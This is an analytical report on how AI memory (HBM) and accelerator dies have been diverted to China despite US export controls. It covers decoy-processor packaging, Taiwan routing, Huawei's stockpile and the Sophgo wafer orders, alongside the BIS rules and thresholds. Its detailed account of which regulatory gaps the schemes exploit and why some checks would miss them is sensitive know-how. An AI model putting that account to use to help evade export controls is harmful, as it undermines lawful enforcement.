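# Earlier schemes for diverting AI memory and accelerators to China, before the HBM smuggling reports of November 2026

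## What did the November 2026 reports describe?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and of the fast memory inside them since December 2024. Neither restriction fully stopped the supply. By 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI, reporters at several US outlets had found widespread evidence of banned chips reaching the country. Sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared or permitted is called diversion. On 2 November 2026, the US technology news site The Information described diversion of the memory alone in *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. It reported that smugglers pair Korean memory with a processor too weak to need an export licence, ship the pair as an ordinary chip, and remove the memory in China.

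### The memory and the package

The memory in the reports is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) sits in its own chips on the motherboard and connects to the processor through fairly narrow channels. To make HBM, a manufacturer piles up several DRAM dies (single pieces of silicon circuitry before packaging) and links them with tiny vertical connections called through-silicon vias. A logic die at the bottom handles traffic between the memory and the processor. Each finished pile is called a stack.

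Several stacks then go beside a processor, on a shared piece of silicon called an interposer. The short distance leaves room for many more parallel channels than ordinary memory allows, and data moves faster while using less power. This matters most in accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C, which are processors built for AI work. They can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data, so they often sit idle. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, compare the accelerator to a factory, with HBM as its stockroom and its conveyor belt. They write that every major maker of AI chips now uses HBM, and that it accounts for half the cost of producing an AI chip. An accelerator with an older generation of HBM is inferior, however fast its processor is.

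The memory maker and the processor maker work separately, and their products are combined only at the end, often by a packaging house, a company that assembles dies and memory into finished chips for others. The United States could therefore control HBM as a product in its own right. The separation also lets a buyer order HBM stacks for one processor while intending them for another.

China has few alternatives to the three companies that, by Grunewald and Akula's figures, account for 97% of HBM wafer production: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, was producing second-generation HBM in early 2026, comparable to what Korean firms first made in 2016. Grunewald and Akula's best guess was that Chinese makers would produce about 7 million stacks in 2026, enough for about 600,000 H100-class accelerators. (They write "dies",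 but the arithmetic only works for whole stacks, assuming eight per accelerator and that 70% of packaged chips function.) They call the estimate highly uncertain but still expect output to fall far short of demand.

In the Korean daily Financial News, 임 and 박 (2026), in *中 HBM의 추격… "韓과 기술격차 2년뿐"[반도체 호황의 그림자]*, collected expert estimates of China's lag in HBM, which ranged from two to six years depending on what was counted. Shin Chang-hwan of Korea University estimated about two years, partly because Chinese firms have begun developing the packaging techniques for stacking memory. Choi Jeong-dong of the analysis firm TechInsights saw a lag of only one or two product generations, but four or five years once he included production yield, heat management and qualifying the memory for accelerators. Kwon Seok-joon of Sungkyunkwan University estimated six years by comparing CXMT's stages of development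 with the dates when Korean firms reached them. Chinese producers had not yet reached stable supply in volume, which matters more to buyers of smuggled memory than the gap in laboratory technology.

### The reported route

The central figure is a man in his forties who speaks fluent Chinese and Korean and has a background in the Korean chip industry. He runs what is on paper an ordinary chip design firm. Its processors are so weak that no data centre would buy them, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, which takes its description of the man from the hardware site Wccftech. The firm doesn't need to sell processors, because designing them is enough to give it a reason to order top-grade HBM in volume.

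Packaging houses in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia then bond the Samsung and SK hynix stacks and the weak processor onto a single substrate. This produces a co-packaged chip, a single package that holds both HBM and a logic die, with the processor serving as a decoy. Stan (2026) reports in *HBM smuggling*, for The Next Web, that the package goes to Hong Kong under the export code for a processor. The code matters because US rules restrict HBM shipped by itself, whereas officials assess a co-packaged chip by its processor's computing performance.

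The packages cross from Hong Kong into mainland China in luggage, car boots and the bags of daily cross-border commuters. Workshops in Shenzhen heat them until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. As 서 (2026) explains in *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지*, published in the Korean business daily Herald Business, heating a stack too fast or for too long can warp or crack it. Many stacks do not survive the process.

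The high price of the memory makes the losses bearable. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, now sells for about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. An accelerator usually needs six to eight stacks, so at that price the memory alone comes to between $24,000 and $32,000.

Most of the buyers are reportedly customers of Huawei, the Chinese technology company whose Ascend accelerators are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei reportedly cannot buy memory from the Korean makers, so it has told some customers to find it themselves. People familiar with its supply chain also told The Information that Huawei had informed some customers about its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, which it describes as twice as powerful as its existing product. Samsung and SK hynix memory would go into much of it, though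 the retellings differ slightly on how much. Stan writes that the chip will run "largely" on Korean memory, while 서's wording is closer to "a considerable part".

The young broker rejected the word smuggler and spoke of contributing to the motherland. A man who orders memory in South Korea was more worried because, he said, several competitors now use his route, which makes it easier for regulators to notice. He planned to sell most of his stake in his company in 2027.

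### How much stands behind the story

Within two days the story had run in the Herald Business, TechRadar, The Next Web, Financial News and Tom's Hardware (*AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*). *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한, 2026), the Financial News article, gave much the same facts. All of these outlets were retelling The Information's report, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the likelihood that the account is true.

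The Information's sources, mostly anonymous, were smugglers, Huawei customers and others who know Huawei's supply chain. The Information acknowledged that the full extent of the smuggling is unclear, and The Next Web said it had not independently verified the report. TechRadar was the bluntest critic, writing in a passage quoted by Stan that the report came with "no shipment volumes, seizures, company names, or failure-rate figures attached". The $4,000 price comes from one broker, who has an interest in making prices sound high. However, people who describe their own part in an illicit trade are at least in a position to know how it works, and the sequence they describe is specific and coherent. The route therefore seems plausible, though the amount smuggled through it is unknown.

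Samsung and SK hynix both told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. These statements could be true even if the story is too, because the route only requires the companies to fill an order from a design firm outside China. The Information pointed out that the US government may still scrutinize the two companies if their memory stacks turn up in Chinese accelerators. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, came under US investigation in 2024 after its silicon appeared in a Huawei product.

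### "Nothing about this approach is new"

The Information reported that the technique "has begun to catch on among smugglers". TechRadar disagreed the next day, writing that "nothing about this approach is new" and citing several precedents.

The closest match dates from April 2025, when the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, was shipping stacks to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip design services firm. Faraday allegedly had the packaging house SPIL join them to a cheap logic die before the packages went to China, where someone could remove the memory. Faraday denied breaking export rules or having any tie to Huawei, and its president said such removal was impossible. TechRadar also cited a September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimate that China had amassed about 13 million stacks, and teardowns that found Samsung and SK hynix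 memory inside the Ascend 910C. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula wrote that the packaging route appeared to be contained.

These items do not all support the claim equally. Only the CoAsia–Faraday allegation involves a decoy processor. A large stockpile shows that Chinese firms bought a lot of memory, much of it directly from Samsung, and a teardown can identify who made a stack but not how it travelled. Grunewald and Akula's February article relies on SemiAnalysis for the judgement that the route had closed, so it is not independent evidence. SemiAnalysis inferred the closure from the revenues of the firms involved, which had returned to normal. The case for an earlier version of the same trick therefore depends heavily on one research firm, much as the case for the 2026 version depends on one newsroom.

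### Stockpiling, gaps, breaches and smuggling

Some of the argument about novelty is about terminology. Grunewald and Akula call the Taiwanese packaging route a "loophole" and, a paragraph later, a "breach". Tom's Hardware ran its version under the question "Is it smuggling if it's technically legal?" The argument covers four kinds of conduct, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

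Lawful stockpiling means buying goods before a restriction on them takes effect. Buyers don't need to disguise such purchases. The US government announced its HBM controls in December 2024, after about nine months of signals that they were coming, and the controls took effect about a month later. Grunewald and Akula report that in that last month alone, Huawei and other Chinese companies received 7 million Samsung stacks, probably worth more than $1 billion. The word "lawful" should be used carefully for Huawei's purchases, because the United States had put the company on its Entity List in 2019. Exports to the foreign organisations on that list need a licence, which is seldom granted.

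On the smugglers' reading, the decoy processor uses a gap in the rule, because the restriction does not cover HBM shipped inside a product that needs no licence, under a code that fits that product. The export may then be permitted even if everyone involved knows its purpose.

A breach is an export made without a required licence. It can happen in the open, with invoices and a customs declaration, if the exporter has misread or misstated what the goods are. TechRadar suspects that the decoy packages were breaches of this kind. The exemption for co-packaged chips covers only those whose dominant function is processing, which is hard to claim for a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. This is a natural reading of the regulation, but it comes from a news site and has no legal authority. If it is correct, the exemption never covered these packages.

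Plain smuggling means taking goods past customs hidden or undeclared. In June 2024, officers at the Shenzhen Bay crossing found 596 server processors in secret compartments in the boot of a Mercedes-Benz, according to the South China Morning Post. At the same crossing on 28 July 2026, Hong Kong Customs seized about 225,000 suspected smuggled chips from the boot of another car bound for the mainland. In South Korea, a firm identified only as "Company A" bought US-made chips and imported them legally, then flew some of them to China without declaring them, in 144 trips between 2020 and 2023, according to Tom's Hardware.

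The route described in the November 2026 reports falls into more than one of these categories. Ordering the stacks and packaging them with a decoy is an attempt to use a gap. Exporting the package as a processor either uses that gap successfully or breaches the rule, depending on how one reads the exemption. Carrying the goods from Hong Kong in luggage and car boots is smuggling if they go undeclared, whatever the US rule permits. This is also the oddest part of the account, because there should be little need to hide a package that had truly cleared as an ordinary processor. Tax may be part of the reason. In the Mercedes case, investigators estimated that the smugglers could have evaded about HK$3 million in tax on a load worth HK$12 million.

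## Which rules did the earlier schemes have to get past?

Whether a shipment uses a gap in the export rules or breaches them depends on their exact wording. Most of the rules for AI hardware come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. BIS restricted powerful processors in October 2022, changed the test for which ones were covered in October 2023, added HBM in December 2024 and tightened the checks on chip factories in January 2025. Since then the US government has changed its policy on two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200. A scheme only had to get past the rules in force when it ran. In mid-2024, for example, nobody needed a decoy processor to send HBM to an ordinary Chinese buyer, because HBM was not yet controlled.

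US export law reaches Korean memory through the foreign direct product rules. These cover a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or tools and the item is going to particular destinations or users. The HBM rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended the rules to memory stacks. American equipment is so common in chip plants that, in a related provision on chipmaking machinery, BIS presumes any integrated circuit was made with at least one US tool.

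### Processors: October 2022 and October 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS added an entry for high-performance chips, 3A090, to its control list and required a licence to send them to China. According to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS soon learned that some chips outside the entry could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it replaced the entry's original test with two simpler paragraphs, a and b. It also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, partly to hinder transshipment, here meaning the routing of chips through a third country to hide that they are bound for China.

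Both paragraphs rest on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of a calculation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this calculation as two operations. A datasheet figure for operations per second usually includes the doubling already, so it only needs to be multiplied by the bit length to get the TPP. BIS's February 2025 correction of *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures*, which reprints the whole entry, gives the example of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts, and the exporter adds up the results for all the chip's processing units.

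The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type that chipmakers generally use at 16 nanometres (nm) and below. All the thresholds, including the later one for memory, are listed below.

| Paragraph | Threshold | Where a licence is needed |
|---|---|---|
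| 3A090.a (processors) | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more | Worldwide on paper |
| 3A090.b (processors) | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except destinations also in A:5 or A:6 |
| 3A090.c (HBM) | Memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre | Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes China |

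Chips with a TPP below 4,800 escape paragraphs a and b altogether if nobody designed or marketed them for data centres.

The worldwide requirement in paragraph a came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Quartz (2026). A narrower requirement remained in force, under which a company headquartered in China needs a licence for these chips even when it buys them through a subsidiary abroad. BIS issued guidance on this requirement in 2026, after questions arose about whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the necessary licences. A spokesperson told Quartz that the requirement had been in place since 2023.

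### Memory: December 2024

Until the end of 2024, a Chinese accelerator maker that was not on the Entity List could lawfully import HBM but not the finished accelerator. BIS added paragraph c because China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM part until 31 December. Chinese companies used the interval to stock up.

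The memory formula is simpler than the one for processors:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

The area is the stack's, or the package's if the stack is inside one. BIS based the control on density instead of bandwidth alone so that designers could not avoid it by using more, smaller stacks.

HBM2E, the generation at issue in the CoAsia–Faraday allegation, makes a useful example. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* gives its top speed as 461 gigabytes per second and puts the area of a memory die between 100 and 125 square millimetres. With an area of 110 square millimetres, the calculation is:

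461 ÷ 110 ≈ 4.2

That is more than twice the limit of 2. The area is uncertain, but the result is above the limit at both ends of the range, at 4.6 for the smallest area and 3.7 for the largest.

Now take a weak processor that performs 20 trillion 8-bit operations a second, counted as a datasheet would count them:

20 × 8 = 160

Paragraphs a and b cover only processors with a TPP of at least 1,600. This processor's TPP is a tenth of that, so its performance density is irrelevant. If the two parts are shipped to China separately, the memory stack needs a licence but the processor does not. If they share a package, the licence requirement depends on whether the law treats the package as memory or as a processor.

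From 31 December 2024, anyone sending loose HBM2E stacks to China needed a licence. BIS states that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the control threshold, and the law firm Covington reads the rule the same way. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the CoAsia–Faraday allegation, describes the rule as covering only memory beyond HBM2E, but the rule's formula does not support that. A second number in the regulations, 3.3, may have caused some confusion. It is the ceiling for a licence exception, but The Next Platform took it for the control limit and concluded that the older HBM2, at about 3.1, could still go to China freely. HBM2E exceeds 3.3 as well on these figures, so it is restricted under either number. The licence requirement gives the alleged packaging scheme a motive that it would lack if SemiAnalysis's description were correct.

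### Why the route runs through Taiwan

The licence requirement for HBM covers far fewer destinations than the one for processors. It applies to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It doesn't cover Taiwan or South Korea, so a Korean manufacturer can sell loose stacks to a Taiwanese chip designer without applying to BIS.

BIS also requires a licence, wherever the memory is delivered, when the exporter knows or has reason to know that it is for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China or Macau. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the control by buying through a branch in Taipei, but a design firm that really is Taiwanese can buy freely.

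This explains why the scheme goes through Taiwan. The memory can travel there loose from Korea because Taiwan is not a restricted destination. Only the shipment to China, which is restricted, needs a legal argument about the package, and by then the memory is part of a chip.

Hong Kong offers no comparable advantage. BIS stopped treating it as a separate destination in December 2020, so a delivery to Hong Kong counts as an export to China. Paragraph c therefore covers Hong Kong without naming it, though it does name Macau. In its January 2025 rule, BIS names Hong Kong and Macau together when it describes China's efforts to obtain advanced chips. Any benefit the smugglers in the November 2026 reports get from stopping in Hong Kong must come from local customs practice or logistics, because US rules treat the goods as already in China.

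A buyer could apply for a licence. BIS presumes approval when the recipient in China, such as a foreign firm's plant, belongs to a company headquartered elsewhere. It presumes denial for all other HBM applications.

### When is a chip with HBM a processor?

The case for the decoy depends on a technical note to paragraph c, in which BIS exempts a chip that combines HBM with logic only if the chip's "dominant function" is processing. Under the next sentence, HBM "permanently affixed to a logic integrated circuit designed as a control interface" remains controlled if that circuit includes a physical layer, the circuitry that sends and receives electrical signals. The entry does not define "dominant function" or give a number for it.

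An exporter of decoy packages would first point to the word "function" and argue that the package computes when it runs, while the memory only supplies the processor with data. The note sets no minimum speed and contains nothing about the buyer's motives or the relative value of the parts. Value would be an awkward test because HBM accounts for much of the cost of a genuine AI chip too.

The exporter could also cite BIS's explanation of the rule. BIS wrote that it was concerned about HBM exported "as a stand-alone commodity", and that once the memory is part of another product, the controls on that product are sufficient. It expected some HBM to end up in consumer electronics that posed no AI concern, so it evidently accepted that weak products containing HBM would circulate without a licence.

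However, "dominant" has to exclude something, because if any working logic were enough, BIS could have exempted every co-packaged chip and left the word out. The exporter has to compare what the package offers as a processor with what it offers as memory, and that comparison counts against a decoy. The package in the worked example, with a single stack, has about 2.9 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each point of TPP. A chip at the ceiling of the January 2026 rule for the H200 would have about 0.3. Relative to its computing power, the decoy has roughly nine times as much memory bandwidth, and each additional stack raises the ratio. An investigator can measure this ratio, but it is not conclusive, because a designer may have legitimate reasons to favour memory over computing.

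The sentence about interface dies supports this side less than it first appears to. Every HBM stack has a logic die at its base, and the sentence is probably there to stop anyone from calling an ordinary stack a co-packaged chip for that reason. A decoy with real computing units was not designed as a control interface, and its memory is not "permanently affixed" in the ordinary sense if the plan is to remove it. But a decoy whose computing units do not work, or for which no software exists, would be hard to distinguish from an interface die.

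A better objection is that BIS's reason for the exemption, which relies on the controls for the finished product, makes sense only if the memory stays inside that product. If the designer, the shipper and the buyer all intend to remove the memory, the processor is closer to packaging. TechRadar's suspicion that decoy shipments are breaches fits this view, although the note refers to the chip's function and doesn't mention anyone's plans for it.

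Whether the exemption applies therefore probably depends on the chip. The case for it is respectable for a slow but working processor that some customer might plausibly use, but poor for a die that nobody would buy for its computing, like those described in the November 2026 reports. An exporter with a datasheet and a working sample could still argue for the exemption, because BIS didn't say how to apply its test.

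A lawful export may not be enough, because the licence requirement also covers transfers within China. BIS defines such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user inside the same foreign country. Once a workshop in Shenzhen has removed a stack, it is loose HBM again, and selling it to a new user appears to need a separate licence. US officials can do little about the workshop, but an exporter outside China who knows of the plan is more exposed to US enforcement.

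### The exception for older memory

BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* permits certain shipments to China without an individual licence if the memory's bandwidth density is below 3.3. The Next Platform estimates that HBM2 falls below that limit but HBM2E does not.

Under the exception, the exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of allied countries, and its ultimate parent cannot be in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. Distributors and other intermediaries cannot receive it, apart from freight forwarders and customs agents hired by the packaging site. The finished chip must stay below the processor thresholds in 3A090. A Chinese facility that also produces advanced chips cannot do the packaging.

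A packaging site with headquarters in the United States or a listed friendly country has to confirm in writing to the memory's producer that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the named designer. Any other site has to return the finished chips to the exporter, which compares the number of stacks inside them with the number originally sent. A discrepancy of more than 1% is a red flag, a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before shipping anything more. If the exporter cannot explain the discrepancy, it has 60 days from discovering it to report to BIS the quantities, the companies involved and the steps it has taken.

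These conditions show that BIS had diversion during packaging in mind from the start. They would have done little against a decoy scheme, because they bind only exporters who use the exception, and a sale of HBM2E to a Taiwanese designer needs neither a licence nor an exception. The count would also show no stacks missing, because the smugglers remove the memory from its packages only after the count.

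A temporary general licence also allows some HBM to enter China for use in other products. It expires on 31 December 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Covington noticed an apparent drafting error in the licence, which lifts a licence requirement that does not apply to HBM but not the one that does. The firm assumed that BIS had meant to lift the one that applies.

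### Foundries: January 2025

The next rule addressed a different deception. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, often have to trust a customer's account of how powerful a chip will be. Since October 2023, BIS had treated an order as suspicious if the product would combine HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits in 3A090. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging house build it into a more powerful product without the foundry seeing it.

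Under the rule of 16 January 2025, which exporters had to follow from 31 January, BIS presumes that a logic chip exported by a foundry or packaging house is a data-centre processor under 3A090.a if it is made at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors. The presumption holds until the exporter shows otherwise. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that the presumption also removes the exception for weaker chips not marketed for data centres.

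The exporter can overcome the presumption with a datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved or that meets its conditions for an "authorized" designer. The foundry can also package the chip outside China, Macau and the other embargoed destinations, and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A packaging house on BIS's approved list can give the same attestation. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for packages without HBM, but stays at 30 billion for packages with HBM.

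A small 16 nm decoy would pass the transistor test. The test counts only transistors on logic dies made with the newer processes, so the memory dies do not add to the total. A 16 nm process fits roughly 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die of 50 square millimetres would have about 1.5 billion, one twentieth of the 30 billion limit. Even a die of 800 square millimetres, about the largest that a modern lithography machine can print according to The Next Platform, would have about 24 billion.

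A scheme could also easily find the companies it needed among those that the rule approved or allowed to count as authorized. The approved packaging houses include ASE Technology Holding, the parent of SPIL, which is the alleged packager in the CoAsia–Faraday allegation. Until 13 April 2026, any Taiwanese designer without a Chinese parent could count as authorized if it agreed to supply information that the foundry would pass on to BIS. After that date, a designer also had to apply for approval, and its authorized status lapsed 180 days after the application.

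BIS wrote the rule to catch strong processors described as weak. The decoy is as weak as its datasheet shows, so nobody has to lie about the processor to satisfy the rule. The vetting form that the foundry must submit for authorized designers might have raised questions, because it covers whether the customer is a legitimate business, whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. But the foundry receives an order for a cheap, weak die, while the expensive HBM order goes to a different company.

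### The H20 and H200

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by notifying a company, without changing the published thresholds. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers to stay under the October 2023 limits. In April 2025 the company disclosed that the US government had told it the chip now needed a licence for China. The government began granting some licences that August.

The larger change came on 15 January 2026, with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS had presumed denial for applications to export the H200 to China. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20. BIS now considers each application on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip still needs a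 licence, since 21,000 is more than four times the threshold in paragraph a.

To meet the conditions, the exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient needs procedures to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment in the United States. Chips made abroad therefore have to enter the country first and would presumably face a 25% tariff, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

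The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a license when the chips would reach China from a third country, including in servers sent through Southeast Asia, or when a Chinese company wants them for a site elsewhere.

The revision also did not ease the rules for HBM shipped on its own, because it applies to processors and does not change the policy for paragraph c. Since January 2026, a Chinese company has had some chance of lawfully importing an H200 with its HBM attached, but an application for the same memory by itself still faces a presumption of denial.

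## How did Huawei obtain foreign memory and processor dies?

Most of the foreign HBM in Huawei's accelerators probably entered China before 31 December 2024, when exporters had to start complying with the HBM rule, so Huawei did not need decoy processors to build up its first large supply. Another Chinese company ordered Huawei's foreign processor dies from TSMC as if they were its own. The memory and the dies both went into the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, which combines two processor dies with eight stacks of memory.

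### Thirteen million stacks

The usual estimate of the memory stockpile, 13 million foreign stacks obtained by China, comes from SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). By its count, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance date. That leaves 1.6 million that came from other makers or were shipped in other ways.

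Samsung had memory to spare because it had largely failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers. Most of what it sold to China was HBM2E in stacks of eight memory dies, according to Epoch AI, with 16 gigabytes in each stack. Eight of them give the 910C its 128 gigabytes, so the stockpile converts into chips as follows:

13,000,000 stacks ÷ 8 stacks per chip = 1,625,000 chips

SemiAnalysis rounds this to 1.6 million. That figure is an upper limit, reached only if every stack went into a 910C and every finished chip worked. If one package in five fails, as Epoch AI assumes, the same memory yields 1.3 million working chips.

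The 13 million figure is itself uncertain. It includes seven million stacks for the 29 days from 2 to 31 December, which is about 240,000 a day and more than Samsung had sent to China in all the time before. The deliveries may have been spread over a longer period, because Patel and colleagues also write that Samsung exported as much as possible "in that one quarter". It is also unclear what the total covers. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published in April 2025, gives 13 million as the stock that Huawei built up before any ban, while the September article gives the same number for China as a whole. Both articles say that some Samsung memory kept arriving after the ban, but neither makes clear whether the total includes it.

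Grunewald and Akula divide the stockpile differently. They write that Huawei and Baidu, a Chinese internet company that also designs AI chips, bought 6 million Samsung stacks, not counting the 7 million delivered in the final month.

| Source of the memory | Patel and colleagues | Grunewald and Akula |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, before the final month | 4.4 million | 6 million |
| Samsung, in the final month | 7 million | 7 million |
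| Other makers and methods | 1.6 million | None listed |
| Total | 13 million | 13 million |

Grunewald and Akula agree with SemiAnalysis on the totals and on the estimate of 1.6 million chips, but they in effect assign 1.6 million more stacks to Samsung. This may be because they subtracted the final month's 7 million from the whole stockpile instead of from Samsung's part of it. SemiAnalysis's breakdown fits the physical evidence better, because investigators have found SK hynix memory in a 910C, and an all-Samsung stockpile could not have supplied it.

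The memory was cheap by later standards. Grunewald and Akula valued the final month's deliveries at more than $1 billion, or a little over $140 a stack. Epoch AI assumes $15 a gigabyte in its smuggling estimates, which would make a 16-gigabyte stack worth $240. A Shenzhen broker's price in November 2026 was about $4,000, though for HBM3E, a much better product.

### How long the stockpile lasted

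Not all of the memory went to Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that 80% did, or 10.4 million stacks, and then estimates how many Huawei had used by the end of 2025. It counts about 300,000 of the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes of memory and so needs four stacks, and 610,000 of the 910C:

(300,000 × 4) + (610,000 × 8) ≈ 6.1 million stacks in working chips

If a fifth of packages failed, Huawei would have used about 7.6 million stacks to make them. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 working 910Cs in 2026.

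Patel and colleagues had expected the shortage sooner, by the end of 2025. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because a modest change in Huawei's share of the stacks or in the failure rate moves the date by months. For example, if Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have entered 2026 with about 1.5 million, enough for 150,000 chips. Epoch AI's model also starts from SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 million stacks, so it can't be used to check that figure.

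On either forecast, Huawei's stock was gone or nearly gone by the time it reportedly began telling customers to find their own memory. The old stacks would not have helped much with its newest design, the Ascend 950DT, which is the HBM version of its 2026 accelerator. Epoch AI notes that HBM2E is too slow for that chip and that the 16-gigabyte stacks do not match its memory configuration.

### Which of the purchases were lawful?

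Baidu was not on the Entity List, so its purchases for its own chips before the HBM rule were lawful, even if they were large and clearly rushed to beat the rule.

Huawei was on the US Entity List, and from 2020 the restrictions on it also covered foreign-made chips produced with American technology. A direct sale of HBM to Huawei would therefore have needed a licence the whole time the stockpile was growing.

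Published accounts differ on how Huawei obtained HBM. Researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote that Bloomberg's August 2024 report of the planned HBM restrictions had given Huawei "ample time to legally acquire HBM chips", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. This is true of the HBM restrictions, which did not yet exist, but it overlooks the separate restrictions on Huawei itself. Patel and colleagues describe diversion instead, writing that Samsung sold to Chinese customers "that funneled this inventory to Huawei". Grunewald and Akula name Huawei as a buyer but don't say which company billed it.

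SemiAnalysis's version is the easiest to reconcile with Samsung's statement that it has no business relationships with restricted entities. If it is right, Samsung's sale and the customer's resale to Huawei raise separate legal questions. Samsung could ship to an unlisted Chinese customer without a licence as long as it had no reason to know that the memory was for Huawei. An order much larger than the customer's own products could use would have been such a reason, but nobody has published the orders. The customer's resale would normally have needed its own licence because Huawei was a listed company, even though the goods never left China.

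This makes "lawful stockpiling" a poor description of most of the 13 million stacks. If about 80% of them ended up with Huawei, most of the stockpile probably passed through at least one transaction that required a licence. No account mentions Huawei or its suppliers obtaining one. The memory arrived before the HBM rule applied, but that shows that the stockpiling was lawful only for the roughly one-fifth that went to other companies.

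### The Sophgo order

TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 but stopped supplying the company in mid-September 2020, when the extended US restrictions took effect. SMIC, China's largest foundry, could make 7 nm dies, but only in small numbers and with many defects. Huawei regained access to TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip design firm.

A foundry usually sells to a design firm rather than to the company that will use the chip. The design firm sends the foundry a layout, receives wafers (discs of silicon that each carry many copies of the die), and sells the chips on. For example, TSMC makes phone chips for Qualcomm and MediaTek that end up in Xiaomi's handsets (Taipei Times, 2025), and this raises no suspicion. Sophgo ordered 7 nm wafers "as if they were their own products" and then diverted them to Huawei, according to a letter to BIS from the chairman of the House Select Committee on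 China (2026). Bloomberg reported that TSMC did not know about the resale because Sophgo did not disclose it.

Several estimates of the quantity exist:

- Patel, Nishball and Xie put the order at about $500 million of wafers and 2.9 million dies.
- Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies matching Sophgo's design and that they had likely gone to Huawei. He gave the figure to Reuters, whose report appears as Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).
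- US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million, all of which Huawei now had.

The $500 million figure in the House letter comes from SemiAnalysis, so it is not an additional estimate. The two SemiAnalysis figures imply a price of about $170 a die.

A 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C two. SemiAnalysis calculates that the supply was enough for 800,000 of the first and 1.05 million of the second:

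800,000 + (2 × 1,050,000) = 2,900,000 dies

Those chips would need about 11.6 million stacks of HBM, at four or eight stacks each. Huawei's foreign stockpiles of memory and dies were therefore enough for roughly the same number of chips, but the dies were easier to replace with domestic production. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies by the end of 2025 that only memory would limit production. It forecast that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

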